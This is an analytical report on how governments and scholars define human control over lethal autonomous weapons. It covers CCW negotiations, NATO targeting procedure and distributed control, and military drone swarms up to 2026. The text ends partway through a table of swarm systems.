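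The ICRC agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that people need not directly control the weapon itself, but must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC saw this as a consequence of existing law, not a new rule, according to the United Nations transcript.

The more consequential dispute was about when people must make the legal determination. The chair's proposal allowed direct or indirect control, provided people determined from the weapon's anticipated effects that its use would comply with the law. Norway feared that a single determination before activation would be enough, even if circumstances later changed. Pakistan distinguished exercising care from being able to restrain the weapon, since a diligent commander may have no means of doing so. Israel objected that IHL does not require a human determination for each use.

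Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the wording meant people must be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one, not that they must exercise constant control.

The group adopted "control and human judgement" on 4 September. Turkey stated that it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and to require no constant direct control, as a United Nations transcript records. The following week, governments described their positions at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

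- The United States praised the explanation of how control and human judgement relate to each other, and wanted more work on how existing IHL applies.
- Russia called human control important for compliance, but would let each state decide on its forms and methods.
- The United Kingdom welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus.
- Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and found the outcome well below its expectations.
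- Brazil welcomed the recognition of control and human judgement, but regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability.
- China welcomed the report without taking a position on the human role.
- India did not take one either, but said that the agreed elements build on the guiding principles.

Russia's position shows that a state's choice of term is a poor guide to how much human involvement it requires. A state that chooses its own forms of "human control" may accept less human involvement than one that insists on "judgement".

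### Where the terms give different verdicts

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. They apply to a case where the commander checks the outskirts of a town for civilians just before launch, and the radar-hunting drone then searches that area for two hours.

| Term | Active protection system | Radar-hunting drone | Piloted drone with homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable if the crew understands what triggers it and limits its use | Doubtful, because the check may soon be out of date | Acceptable if the pilot really examined the target |
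| Appropriate levels of human judgement | Acceptable after proper testing and training | Acceptable if the commander had good grounds at launch | Acceptable |
| Human-machine interaction | Acceptable if its use is lawful | Acceptable if its use is lawful | Acceptable if its use is lawful |
| Human responsibility | People are answerable; no verdict on use | People are answerable; no verdict on use | People are answerable; no verdict on use |
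| Control and human judgement | Acceptable, since control may be indirect | Disputed | Acceptable |

The active protection system causes little disagreement, unless "control" means that somebody approves every shot. It attacks missiles and shells, which nobody could mistake for civilian property if the sensors work, so the crew mainly has to consider who might be standing nearby when it fires. Its defensive purpose does not exempt it from the GGE's characterisation of LAWS, because the chair recorded that the characterisation depends on capability, not purpose.

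For the radar-hunting drone, the terms differ in how long a human assessment remains valid. Measures taken before launch can be enough under Israel's reading of "control and human judgement", while Norway's may require someone to reassess the attack if a bus stops beside the radar. The disagreement would almost disappear over open sea with no civilian ships nearby.

The homing missile is usually the easy case. The chair recorded a difference between a group of targets that the attackers identify and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. In another United Nations transcript, Israel argued that when people have chosen the specific target, they have already made the critical judgement.

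If software proposes the target and a pilot has five seconds to approve it, the pilot remains responsible, but their control is hardly meaningful. The July 2024 draft covered weapons that need only nominal human input after activation, which Article 36 welcomed as a way to close a loophole. The December 2025 draft no longer contained that provision.

### The American argument for attacking unknown targets

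The U.S. government's commentary distinguishes three scenarios for autonomous functions:

1. They help to strike a specific target or group of targets that a commander or operator has chosen, for instance by making a missile home in on it.
2. They inform a person's decision about what to strike.
3. They select and engage specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

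The homing missile belongs to the first scenario. In the second, where a machine advises a person on targets, the United States would consider how often the machine misidentifies civilian objects as military ones, how much weight the person gives its assessment, and how urgent the decision is. Such a system is not a LAWS because a person selects the target, although a hurried person may simply follow its advice.

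The active protection system and the radar-hunting drone fall under the third scenario, the most controversial. The American argument that this scenario can comply with IHL has four main premises.

One argument is that international humanitarian law binds people and states, not machines, so it is the commander's decision that must be lawful, judged on the information available at the time. Critics can accept this and still argue that the commander's duties continue after launch. Norway reads the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring reassessment when circumstances change. The United States and Turkey are not parties to that protocol, though the American commentary accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

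The next premise is that commanders can respect distinction without knowing the individual target. They can do this by using the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, or by intending to attack a class of military objectives, such as incoming projectiles, with a weapon reliable enough to hit only those. The commentary does not specify how reliable is "sufficient". Members of the class must also remain military objectives. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts military radars, which are military objectives by nature, with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon that recognises the bus perfectly can still attack it unlawfully once it has returned to civilian use.

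The argument also requires that commanders can judge proportionality in advance. They would estimate how many civilians will be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it performs, how many military objectives it may find, what risk each engagement poses and how much precautions will help. They would weigh these estimates against the expected military advantage, which may include diverting enemy resources or protecting their own forces.

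An estimate for a whole mission averages over very different situations. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that a bus with forty passengers will be beside the radar when the drone attacks. The expected loss is two lives, which a commander might consider acceptable for an important radar. At the moment of attack, however, either nobody or forty people are at risk, and someone watching could tell which. Artillery crews also act on estimates, but a shell lands within minutes at most, while the drone may search for hours.

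The last premise is that feasible precautions can keep the remaining risk within the law. The commentary says only that precautions "may include" warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. If nobody monitors the weapon, nobody will notice when an attack becomes unlawful and should be cancelled. If monitoring is not feasible, for example because the enemy jams communications, the United States could argue that the law does not require it. Critics would conclude that the commander should not launch the weapon in those conditions.

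The argument works well for an active protection system, whose targets are distinctive and whose engagements last seconds. It is plausible for a radar-hunting drone with a short search over empty terrain. It is much weaker over a town, where every premise depends on predictions about civilians who move around.

### Dignity, agency and accountability

Some people would object to a machine determining who dies even if the weapon complied with IHL. Article 36 holds that using these weapons to target people violates human dignity and that states should prohibit it, as Minor explains. In this view, the weapon reduces a person to sensor readings that match a profile, and nobody considers that person before the attack.

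One objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers have long killed people they never saw. A defender can answer that an artillery officer at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. But it is hard to say which weapons the argument rules out. A drone that matches radar signals does not target people, even if it kills the three soldiers operating the radar. If dignity requires somebody to consider each death, those soldiers have the same claim as anyone else, but if it only forbids using people as target profiles, the drone does not violate it.

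In 2019, Austria, Brazil and Mexico made the argument from agency, that a human decision matters in its own right. Norway raised a related concern in 2026, that delegating more and more tasks to machines diminishes the human presence in the use of force. But launching an autonomous weapon is also a human decision, so the argument needs the further claim that the decision must concern the particular attack, not just the mission.

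The ICRC's case against using autonomous weapons to target people relies more on practical concerns. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. Better sensors could in principle weaken that objection, but would not affect the arguments from dignity and agency.

Panama argued in September 2026 that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime. The United States replies that using a machine never excuses anyone, and that commanders, developers and officials are all responsible for their own decisions.

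Yet the same commentary states that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation of IHL. If the drone mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one, perhaps nobody has broken the law, provided the developers tested it properly and the commander relied on the results in good faith. The United States can fairly say that the same is true when an ordinary missile malfunctions. The disagreement is about whether autonomy will make such cases more common, and whether a commander who launches a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict is already at fault.

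The main reply to the moral case is that machines might reduce civilian harm. Russia said in September 2026 that LAWS could reduce it significantly. The American commentary gives five examples: munitions that disable themselves, better awareness of civilians, better estimates of an attack's effects, more precise automated targeting, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. These are possible benefits, not evidence that autonomous weapons have saved lives. A person could still approve every target with at least the first three in use, so they support better technology more than letting a machine select targets.

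If autonomous selection turned out to spare civilians, the reply would be much stronger. Anyone who values human control only because it protects civilians would then have reason to give some of it up. Someone who thinks human decisions matter in themselves could still refuse, but would have to accept more civilian deaths.

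## Where in a military operation people decide

The competing terms for the human role mostly concern the person who uses a weapon, such as a commander who launches a drone or a pilot who fires a missile. In a planned operation, many other people make decisions before that person acts. Armed forces organise these decisions through *command and control*, and guiding principle (d) calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control".

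### Command, control and the three levels

Command is the authority to decide what forces should do, and control is the means by which a commander gets them to do it and checks the result. A general who orders an air force to cut off an enemy's ammunition supply within a week is exercising command. The general's staff exercise control when they divide the task among squadrons, follow their reports and find that two bridges are still standing. In *Swarm Robotics*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) describe command and control as a continuous loop, because what the staff learn through control leads to new commands. The loop depends on communication in both directions, since a commander who has lost contact with a unit can neither give it new orders nor find out what it has done.

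"Control" therefore has a different meaning here than it usually has in Geneva. Diplomats tend to talk about control over a weapon, while in military definitions it is an authority over subordinate organisations that includes responsibility for implementing orders. Even soldiers do not use the words uniformly, and many countries merge the two.

Most major armed forces distinguish three levels of command:

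- *Strategic* command translates a political aim into military objectives, and allocates forces and restrictions on their use.
- *Operational* command turns those objectives into concrete tasks for the forces in a region.
- *Tactical* command directs the units, crews and weapons that carry out the tasks and may come into contact with the enemy.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Western armies typically define the levels by the size of the unit, whereas Russia defines them by the unit's mission, so a Russian brigade that could decide a war may count as a strategic asset. Countries also differ in how much they delegate. Russian commanders are said to develop the course of action themselves, a task that American commanders leave to their staff. India's doctrine combines "centralised intent" with decentralised execution, which lets subordinates work out how to achieve the commander's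 aims.

### One planned strike, from political aim to release

UNIDIR's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, depicts the decisions behind an attack as an iceberg, with the political decision to intervene at the bottom and the attack itself as the visible tip. The terminology comes partly from Western doctrine, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think the ideas apply more broadly.

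A night strike by an F-16 on a military compound helps illustrate the framework. The details of who decides come mostly from NATO's procedure, which Merel Ekelhof (2018) pieced together in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* from doctrine, training courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research.

The operation begins with a political aim. A government acting alone, the UN Security Council or an alliance can decide to intervene. In NATO the decision belongs to the North Atlantic Council, in which every member state has a representative. The Council sets the objectives and the desired end state, and approves broad categories of target such as air defences or military supplies. Planners further down cannot put a target on their list unless the Council has approved its category.

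The strategic level adds rules of engagement, which define when armed forces may use force and how much. They can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. Political authorities also set a "non-combatant casualty threshold", the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs more senior approval. UNIDIR distinguishes this threshold from proportionality. If the threshold is five, a strike expected to kill six civilians needs that approval, although it may be lawful if the target is important enough. A strike expected to kill two doesn't need it, but would still be unlawful if the target hardly mattered.

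At the operational level, a joint force commander runs the campaign. Analysts identify targets by studying how the enemy's forces work as a system, which can take months. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct and that attacking each target would be consistent with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's objectives. The air, land, maritime and special operations components then nominate targets. After hearing from legal, political and other advisers, the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. The people who prepare the list of targets influence this decision considerably. If they list a compound but not the fuel depot behind it, the commander will probably never consider the depot.

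Specialists next work out which type of weapon, and how many, would have the desired effect, a task known as "weaponeering". For this strike they recommend bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. These bombs work through cloud and do not require the pilot or anyone else to see the target.

The staff also use software to estimate the civilian harm that this weapon would cause at this target, and they may recommend precautions. The commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality. For the compound, the estimated risk is low as long as the crew take the recommended precautions. When the estimate is low, the pilot may later be allowed to decide to attack without asking again.

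The commander gives final approval and orders the air component to carry out the strike. Its planners go through similar steps in more detail. They may consider the hour of the attack, civilians' daily routines, the spread of fragments, and what to do if the crew loses communications. The pilot receives the coordinates, the aim points, the harm estimate and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain.

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) describes how little the pilot decides. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The bomb's computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful. Staff assess the results afterwards and use them to plan further operations, although damage and civilian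 deaths can be hard to establish from the air.

This is a favourable example, because the planners had plenty of time. In "dynamic" targeting, forces pursue targets that they discover too late for the full process. They go through largely the same steps, but much faster, and a pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol. Such missions are not unusual. Ekelhof writes that NATO states learned in the Balkans, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or at most weeks. UNIDIR's framework also leaves out self-defence and direct combat, so it barely covers active protection systems.

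### The argument that control is distributed

Ekelhof concludes from strikes like this one that the debate on autonomous weapons focuses too much on the final decision to attack. If human control requires the person who releases a weapon to make an informed judgement about the target, the F-16 pilot barely exercises it, even though people chose the target. The pilot does know what the target is and what the bomb should do to it, but pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion resembles the nominal control that Article 36 rejects.

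Ekelhof thinks people should ask how the military organisation as a whole keeps control over critical decisions, and that asking about the pilot may be the wrong approach. Several people make those decisions at different stages, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. She calls this *distributed control*, and warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of how armies choose targets could weaken existing law.

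Her argument is also relevant to software that does not fire weapons. A program that sorts drone footage can influence which buildings are put on a target list, but a rule about weapons would probably not cover it. Ekelhof reported in 2018 that American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of their drone footage, one reason the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate some of the work. The use of such software has since grown. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Israeli databases that use AI to track thousands of targets ahead of a conflict, and an American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, that manages and automates parts of the targeting process. It adds that the human and organisational side has received far less attention.

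Some empirical evidence supports looking beyond the final decision. The American research organisation CNA (2018) examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing narrowly on "the trigger pull" would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a broader safety net that includes good practice in targeting, policy and testing. This is good evidence that a human decision at the end is not enough, but it does not show that an operation can do without one.

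Ekelhof's criticism also fits some of her opponents better than others. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes Article 36 as having called for control over individual attacks. An attack involves more than pressing a switch, so a commander who studies the compound, chooses the hour and orders the strike could well meet Article 36's standard, even if the pilot sees only cloud. It is harder to say whether decisions that people make before anyone has a particular attack in mind, such as approving a category of targets, should count towards the control that a rule requires.

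### Objections to distributed control

One worry is that when many people share control, no one may really have it. Ekelhof accepts part of this, writing that responsibility for critical decisions is already spread across the targeting process and that new technology could shift more of it to superiors or developers, or result in a lack of accountability. But she also points out that a long process gives people several opportunities to check each other's work. A military hierarchy also assigns decisions to specific people, so it is usually possible to establish who approved a target.

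It may still be difficult to hold anyone responsible. Suppose an analyst wrongly labels a school as a barracks. The lawyer, the commander and the pilot all rely on that label, so their approvals are not really independent checks. Each may have acted reasonably on the information they had. Distributed control can prevent such a mistake only if someone has a clear duty to verify the label and enough time to do it.

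Another objection is that early decisions cannot account for later changes. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that serves as a command centre one week but has civilians in it again the next. She replies that targeting is a continuous process in which staff keep updating their intelligence. UNIDIR's framework likewise includes tracking the target, reassessing whether the attack is lawful, and suspending or cancelling it if necessary. This works if somebody is watching and can still stop the attack. The F-16 pilot cannot see through the cloud, so the strike depends heavily on the compound not having changed since staff last checked it.

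The F-16 strike also differs from an attack by an autonomous weapon in that people selected and checked the particular compound and the bomb only had to fly to it, whereas nobody checks the individual radar that the radar-hunting drone attacks. The F-16 example shows that the people in control may be far from the cockpit, but not that their early decisions are sufficient when the weapon itself selects the target.

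Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that such weapons can be lawful in many situations if states follow steps similar to NATO's. He adds that people must decide when and how to use the weapon based on the circumstances at the time. This requirement rules out relying on a plan that is clearly out of date, but it does not settle how long a drone may search after launch.

The third objection is legal. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This supports Ekelhof to some extent, because it includes planners and does not single out the person who fires the weapon. But it does not cover everyone who influences an attack. A diplomat who approves "air defences" as a category of target has hardly planned the attack on a particular radar, and neither has an engineer who trained the software to recognise it.

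The people with these duties need help from others to fulfil them. Voss writes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that decision-makers need intelligence analysis when they determine whether something is a military objective, judge proportionality and take precautions. Defenders of distributed control can reply that the process exists to provide this support. Under Article 82 of the protocol, for instance, states must make legal advisers available to commanders. This dependence on others is a good reason to regulate the earlier stages as well, but somebody must still be accountable for the attack.

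### A swarm in the chain of command

A swarm consists of several robots that coordinate their actions to work towards a shared goal. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli place it at the tactical level, even if operational or strategic commanders decide to deploy it. Before the launch, people set the mission's objectives, gather intelligence, develop potential targets, and decide which weapons to use and under what conditions. A person then gives the deployment order, which may be anything from a pre-programmed set of behaviours to a general goal. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest one could argue that, from then on, the swarm itself exercises tactical control over its units.

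Tactical control is the detailed, usually local direction of the movements a mission requires. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy a radar, and the drone due to attack it breaks down. With crewed aircraft, the flight leader would send another pilot, whereas the drones in a swarm select a replacement themselves, for example by comparing how close each one is and what it carries. This coordination affects only which drone attacks if a person has already chosen the radar, but it may also determine what the swarm attacks if the swarm has to find its own targets.

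A swarm does not fit easily into the existing chain of command. It cannot hold the authority and responsibility that military control involves, as a flight leader can, and guiding principle (b) rules out transferring accountability to a machine. The swarm takes over much of the flight leader's work, but the authority remains with a commander who does not make the local decisions and may not know about them until later.

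Where people decide also affects criminal liability. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, a commander can be liable for failing to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates. Spadaro notes that the doctrine requires a punishable subordinate who has committed the crime, and that control over subordinates is different from control over weapons. If a flight leader deliberately attacks a bus full of civilians, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent it. If a swarm attacks the bus, there may be no subordinate to punish, so prosecutors would have to look for a crime in someone's own conduct, such as the commander's decision to launch. Spadaro still considers the doctrine useful for determining how commanders must supervise their forces.

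Delegating to a swarm also differs from delegating to people. India's "centralised intent" assumes that subordinates understand what their commander wants and can apply it to a situation nobody foresaw. A flight leader who has lost radio contact can break off an attack after seeing a bus beside the radar. A swarm can do so only if its software recognises the bus and treats it as a reason to stop. The commander could keep more decisions for people but cannot direct every robot in a large swarm, so people increasingly have to control the swarm as a whole.

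According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, swarm engineers generally use "command" for the instructions people give and "control" for the algorithms that carry them out. An engineer who reports excellent control over a swarm may therefore mean that the robots coordinate well without human help, but a diplomat would understand almost the opposite.

Some experts think swarms need new models of command and control, while others maintain that technology has not changed the fundamental principles. A commander can remain responsible for their forces, as the traditional principles require. But if no flight leader is there to notice the bus, an army has to give that task to somebody else, or launch the swarm only where a bus is very unlikely to appear.

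## What a swarm is and why swarms are used as a test case

People use the word "swarm" for many things, from three drones that share a task to hundreds of attack drones that merely fly on the same night. Coordination matters for the human role because drones that coordinate take over decisions that a flight leader would otherwise make. If the drones don't coordinate, a rule that works for one of them can apply to each.

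The idea of a robot swarm comes from animals. As far as biologists can tell, no bird directs a flock of starlings. Each bird reacts to its neighbours, and these reactions produce the movement of the whole flock. Swarming is also an old military tactic in which several units converge on an enemy from different directions, as horse archers did in the fourth century. Robots can use that tactic too, but they count as a swarm because of how they coordinate, whatever tactic they use.

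### Five features and three examples

Neither engineers nor diplomats have agreed on a definition. The working definition that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli proposed is broad: several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. They also thought that a debate over definitions would be contentious in the CCW, so they described swarms by five features:

- *Mass:* There are many robots and only a few people controlling them. Some experts accept a swarm of two, while others require at least 40.
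- *Diversity:* The robots may be identical, or they may differ, for example if some carry cameras and others carry weapons. Mixed swarms are harder to build.
- *Collective behaviour:* The robots work together, and simple interactions between them can produce complex behaviour in the group.
- *Communication within the swarm:* The robots exchange information, for instance by radio or infrared, or they observe each other, as fish in a school do.
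- *Autonomy and decentralisation:* Each robot runs the software itself and reacts to its surroundings, usually without a central controller.

Mass and diversity are poor tests of whether something is a swarm, and the other three features are better ones. If a treaty set the minimum at 40 robots, an army could avoid the limit by launching 39. Diversity isn't required, since a swarm can consist of identical robots.

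Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics fails all three. The company flew 1,218 drones, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each of them, and they could not make their own decisions. Programmers had planned every path in advance to form pictures in the sky. If one drone had failed, the others would presumably have flown on and left a gap. Drones in such shows may detect each other to avoid collisions, but this is very limited coordination.

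The 2016 Perdix test involved less than a tenth as many drones but comes much closer to the definition. The US Department of Defense released 103 Perdix microdrones in mid-air to try out a surveillance mission. Air force planners had asked for a flight plan for each drone, but nobody could provide one, because the drones worked out their own paths during the flight and adapted to the formation. The planners had to reserve a box of airspace instead.

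A team that follows a shared plan is harder to classify. In its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) project, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed a group of sophisticated uncrewed vehicles that all carry the same plan. The vehicles recommend actions to a human supervisor, who can approve or reject them. Outsiders regularly called CODE a swarm, but its project manager disagreed. CODE fits the working definition of a swarm, but not the narrower view that a swarm consists of fairly simple robots following local rules.

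The distinction between teams and swarms is quite useful for thinking about human control, though some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed found it unhelpful. A supervisor can read a team's plan and change it before the robots act, but a swarm whose robots only follow local rules has no overall plan to read.

Researchers also disagree about how decentralised a swarm must be. In *Towards applied swarm robotics*, Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) criticise colleagues who treat decentralisation as a strict requirement, and argue that a swarm can use central components where they help. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli likewise include designs in which one robot instructs the others. But if a person instructs every robot, the group is arguably no longer a swarm. So the claim that nobody steers each robot in a swarm is partly true by definition, rather than purely a finding about the technology.

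It can be very difficult to tell from the outside whether robots are coordinating. Verbruggen's *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65* lists 17 swarm projects with a military or security purpose that the European Union had funded or coordinated by 2019. For two of them, there was not enough information to tell whether they involved a swarm or some other group of robots. During a CCW meeting in 2017, campaigners released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional video warning about armed microdrones. Its viewers see many drones but cannot tell whether they communicate.

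### The method of the 2020 study

UNIDIR published Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's report in April 2020, as the GGE began two years of work on a framework for LAWS. In its press release, *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations* (2020), UNIDIR presented the report as support for that work and as a reason to review the traditional understanding of "human control".

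Between October and December 2019, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reviewed the literature, interviewed 21 people, and then held a focus group in Washington on 3 December with 15 experts in swarming, human-machine teaming, and command and control. They found no army that had put a swarm into operation, so they could not study how armies used them. Existing military swarms were still being developed or demonstrated.

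This method works well for finding out which designs engineers are working on, what they mean by "control", and where they disagree. Some experts thought that appropriate human involvement contradicts the idea of a swarm, while others thought the right design could achieve it. This disagreement among specialists is reasonable evidence that the question was open in 2019.

The interviews can't show how common either view was, because the 21 people interviewed were not a representative sample. Many were anonymous, so readers don't know whether a confident claim came from someone selling swarms. Many of the military projects in the report are American, and Russian or Chinese engineers might have described their work differently. Most importantly, nobody could observe how well a commander controls a swarm when an enemy is jamming its radio links and firing on the drones.

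Laboratory results are a weak substitute for such observations. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe a "deployment gap", in which software that works on one type of robot fails on another, even when both robots are real rather than simulated. Laboratory robots are often so limited that experiments on carrying objects typically involve no actual objects. A swarm that performs well in the laboratory may therefore perform badly over a battlefield.

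Swarms were a sensible choice for a case study. By 2019 the technology was developed enough for engineers to explain how people might control it, but states did not yet depend on it. Diplomats could therefore discuss specific designs without asking any state to give up a weapon already in service.

### The argument from swarms

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not set out their argument as a list, but it amounts to the following:

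1. The debate on autonomous weapons has mostly assumed one operator with one weapon, or a few.
2. Nobody can directly control each robot in a swarm.
3. The robots also act on one another, so knowing each robot's rules is not enough to know what the group will do.
4. People may still be able to control the swarm as a whole.
5. Any notion of human control must therefore specify whether control over the whole is enough.

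It is fair to say that the diplomacy has assumed one operator and one weapon. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, helps explain why this assumption was easy to accept. With some older autonomous weapons, such as those that shoot down incoming projectiles, the operator is beside the weapon, can see changes around it, and understands the simple characteristics that trigger it. PAX lists cooperation between systems among the developments that make human control harder to maintain, along with more complex target recognition and greater mobility.

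The picture of a lone operator controlling a single weapon does not describe warfare very accurately. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the most important target, the second the next, and so on, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A crew that fires such a salvo is already responsible for several weapons that divide targets among themselves. Ekelhof's work on targeting also suggests that the picture was never quite accurate, because many people share control over even a single bomb.

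Nobody can steer every robot in a swarm of a hundred drones, but this is less clear for a swarm of three. None of the main standards for the human role requires steering anyway. Meaningful human control, the most demanding of them, requires people to understand the weapon and decide on each attack, which they can do without steering it.

Swarming concerns how robots coordinate, while the debate on LAWS is mainly about who selects the target. The radar-hunting drone selects its own target without being part of a swarm. Twenty coordinating drones sent by a commander to destroy one particular radar are a swarm, but they do not select targets in the sense that worries most critics. A ban on swarms would therefore cover some weapons under close human control and miss many that lack such control.

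The separation is not perfect, because coordination can affect the harm an attack causes. Suppose the planners expected a drone with a small warhead to hit the radar, but that drone breaks down and the swarm replaces it with one that carries a larger warhead. The target is the same, but the larger blast may kill people in a nearby bus who would have survived the planned attack. A commander who approves only the target has not approved that risk, unless the planners assessed the harm for every drone that might attack.

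The V2U, a Russian drone, illustrates how robots can affect one another even under a simple rule. Its wings come in different colours, which help the drones to recognise each other and attack in order. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same, as The Straits Times reports. This is the unintended result of a sensible rule, brief poor visibility and each drone's reliance on another.

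Engineers can foresee this particular failure and test for it, which suggests that interaction between robots makes prediction harder but not always impossible. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving a group's behaviour from the rules of its members, and experts disagree about how serious a problem that is.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2016), a group of scientists, raised a harder version of the problem, in which two hostile swarms meet. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the swarms will interact. Noel Sharkey, who spoke for the group, concluded that nobody could guarantee compliance with IHL in such an encounter. All wars involve secret tactics and unpredictable battles, but human commanders can notice that an encounter is going badly wrong and stop. Machines that react within fractions of a second may leave them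 no time to do so.

### The doubts of 2016 and the question they raise

The most important disagreement is over whether people can control a swarm as a whole, and whether that would be enough. At the third informal expert meeting on LAWS, held in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 2016, Sharkey argued that one person in charge of a swarm can observe the collective and possibly control it, but cannot examine the individual attacks. In his view, it would be extremely difficult to call such control meaningful.

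The meeting's chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, recorded similar doubts in his report. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote him as writing that future attacks would probably involve swarms with complementary capabilities, and that it was unclear how people could maintain meaningful control over the use of force. He also mentioned that interaction between several systems could make LAWS less predictable, and some participants considered autonomous swarms inherently unpredictable.

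Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat the expectation of future swarm attacks as one that states recognise, but the evidence for this is thin. The meeting's mandate, reproduced by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), asked Biontino, as chair, to submit his report "in his personal capacity", so it was not an agreed document. Parts of his passage on swarms are also very close to Sharkey's statement, including the description of swarms as "force multipliers", so the passage may reflect what one organisation told the meeting more than what governments believed.

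Sharkey's objection is still a good one, and its strength depends on what is left for the swarm to decide. If people have chosen and checked every target, they have examined the attacks in advance, even if they cannot follow each drone. They are in roughly the same position as the F-16 pilot who bombs a compound through cloud. If the swarm instead searches a town for radars and attacks whatever matches, nobody examines the individual attacks at any stage. A supervisor who can recall the whole swarm has real power over it, but may have no reason to use that power until a drone has already hit the bus.

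Ekelhof and Persi Paoli reply that a loss of human control is "not an inevitable consequence" of swarming, though they accept that it may occur in some circumstances. Swarms can be commanded and designed in different ways, which supports this modest claim, but the claim could be true even if most useful swarms were poorly controlled. To refute Sharkey, they would have to show that controlling a swarm as a whole lets people make the judgements the law requires about each attack, and they leave that question open.

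A swarm adds little to the debate about target selection, because a single radar-hunting drone already raises the question of whether a commander can approve a search instead of an attack. But a swarm makes the usual compromise, human supervision during the attack, much harder. With one drone, an army that worries about an outdated assessment can assign an operator to watch the video and abort the attack. With a hundred, it would need a hundred operators, which defeats the purpose of having a swarm, or it must accept that one person watches the group and misses most of the details.

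Governments can leave the phrase "human control" vague when they discuss one drone, because someone may well be watching it. For a large swarm, they have to decide whether a person must control each attack, each drone or only the group.

### What armed forces use in 2025 and 2026

The finding that no military swarm was operational is now out of date, though how far depends on the definition of a swarm. Under a broad definition, it was doubtful even in 2020, because Brimstone missiles had been dividing up targets for years. If a swarm must be large and decentralised, the finding may still be nearly correct. Kegeleirs and Birattari wrote in 2025 that nobody had reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm, but their statement does not cover military use.

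News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war and gives Russia's large Shahed attacks as an example. Many drones launched at once can overwhelm air defences without coordinating with each other, just as Intel's drones could form a picture without doing so. Identifying a swarm requires knowing whether the drones change their behaviour in response to one another, which footage of an attack rarely reveals.

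Armies want drones that coordinate with one another mainly because drones need so many people to run them. Even the smallest can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has an especially strong reason to have one operator handle several drones. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, now Ukraine's defence minister, said that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on swarms and that the first should enter service by the end of that year.

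Officials were still cautious more than a year later. The deputy commander-in-chief, Andriy Lebedenko, told the news agency AFP that Ukraine's swarm projects were not yet large-scale (blue News, *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*, 2026). The head of the defence ministry's new AI centre said swarms were in a test phase. By November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reported that a battalion had doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by flying drones in groups.

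The table compares public accounts of six systems, some of which leave open how the drones work together.

| System | What the drones do together | What people decide | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Fly to an area, circle there and communicate by radio | The area, the targets and when to strike | Maker and a soldier, in The Straits Times |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | One scout and two bombers work as a group | The target | Maker, in The Straits Times and blue News |
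| Multi-drone control (Ukraine) | Follow routes that a system calculates to avoid collisions | The area; an operator flies each drone in the final minutes | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| V2U (Russia) | Attack targets in order of priority and take over after a miss | Unclear | The Straits Times |
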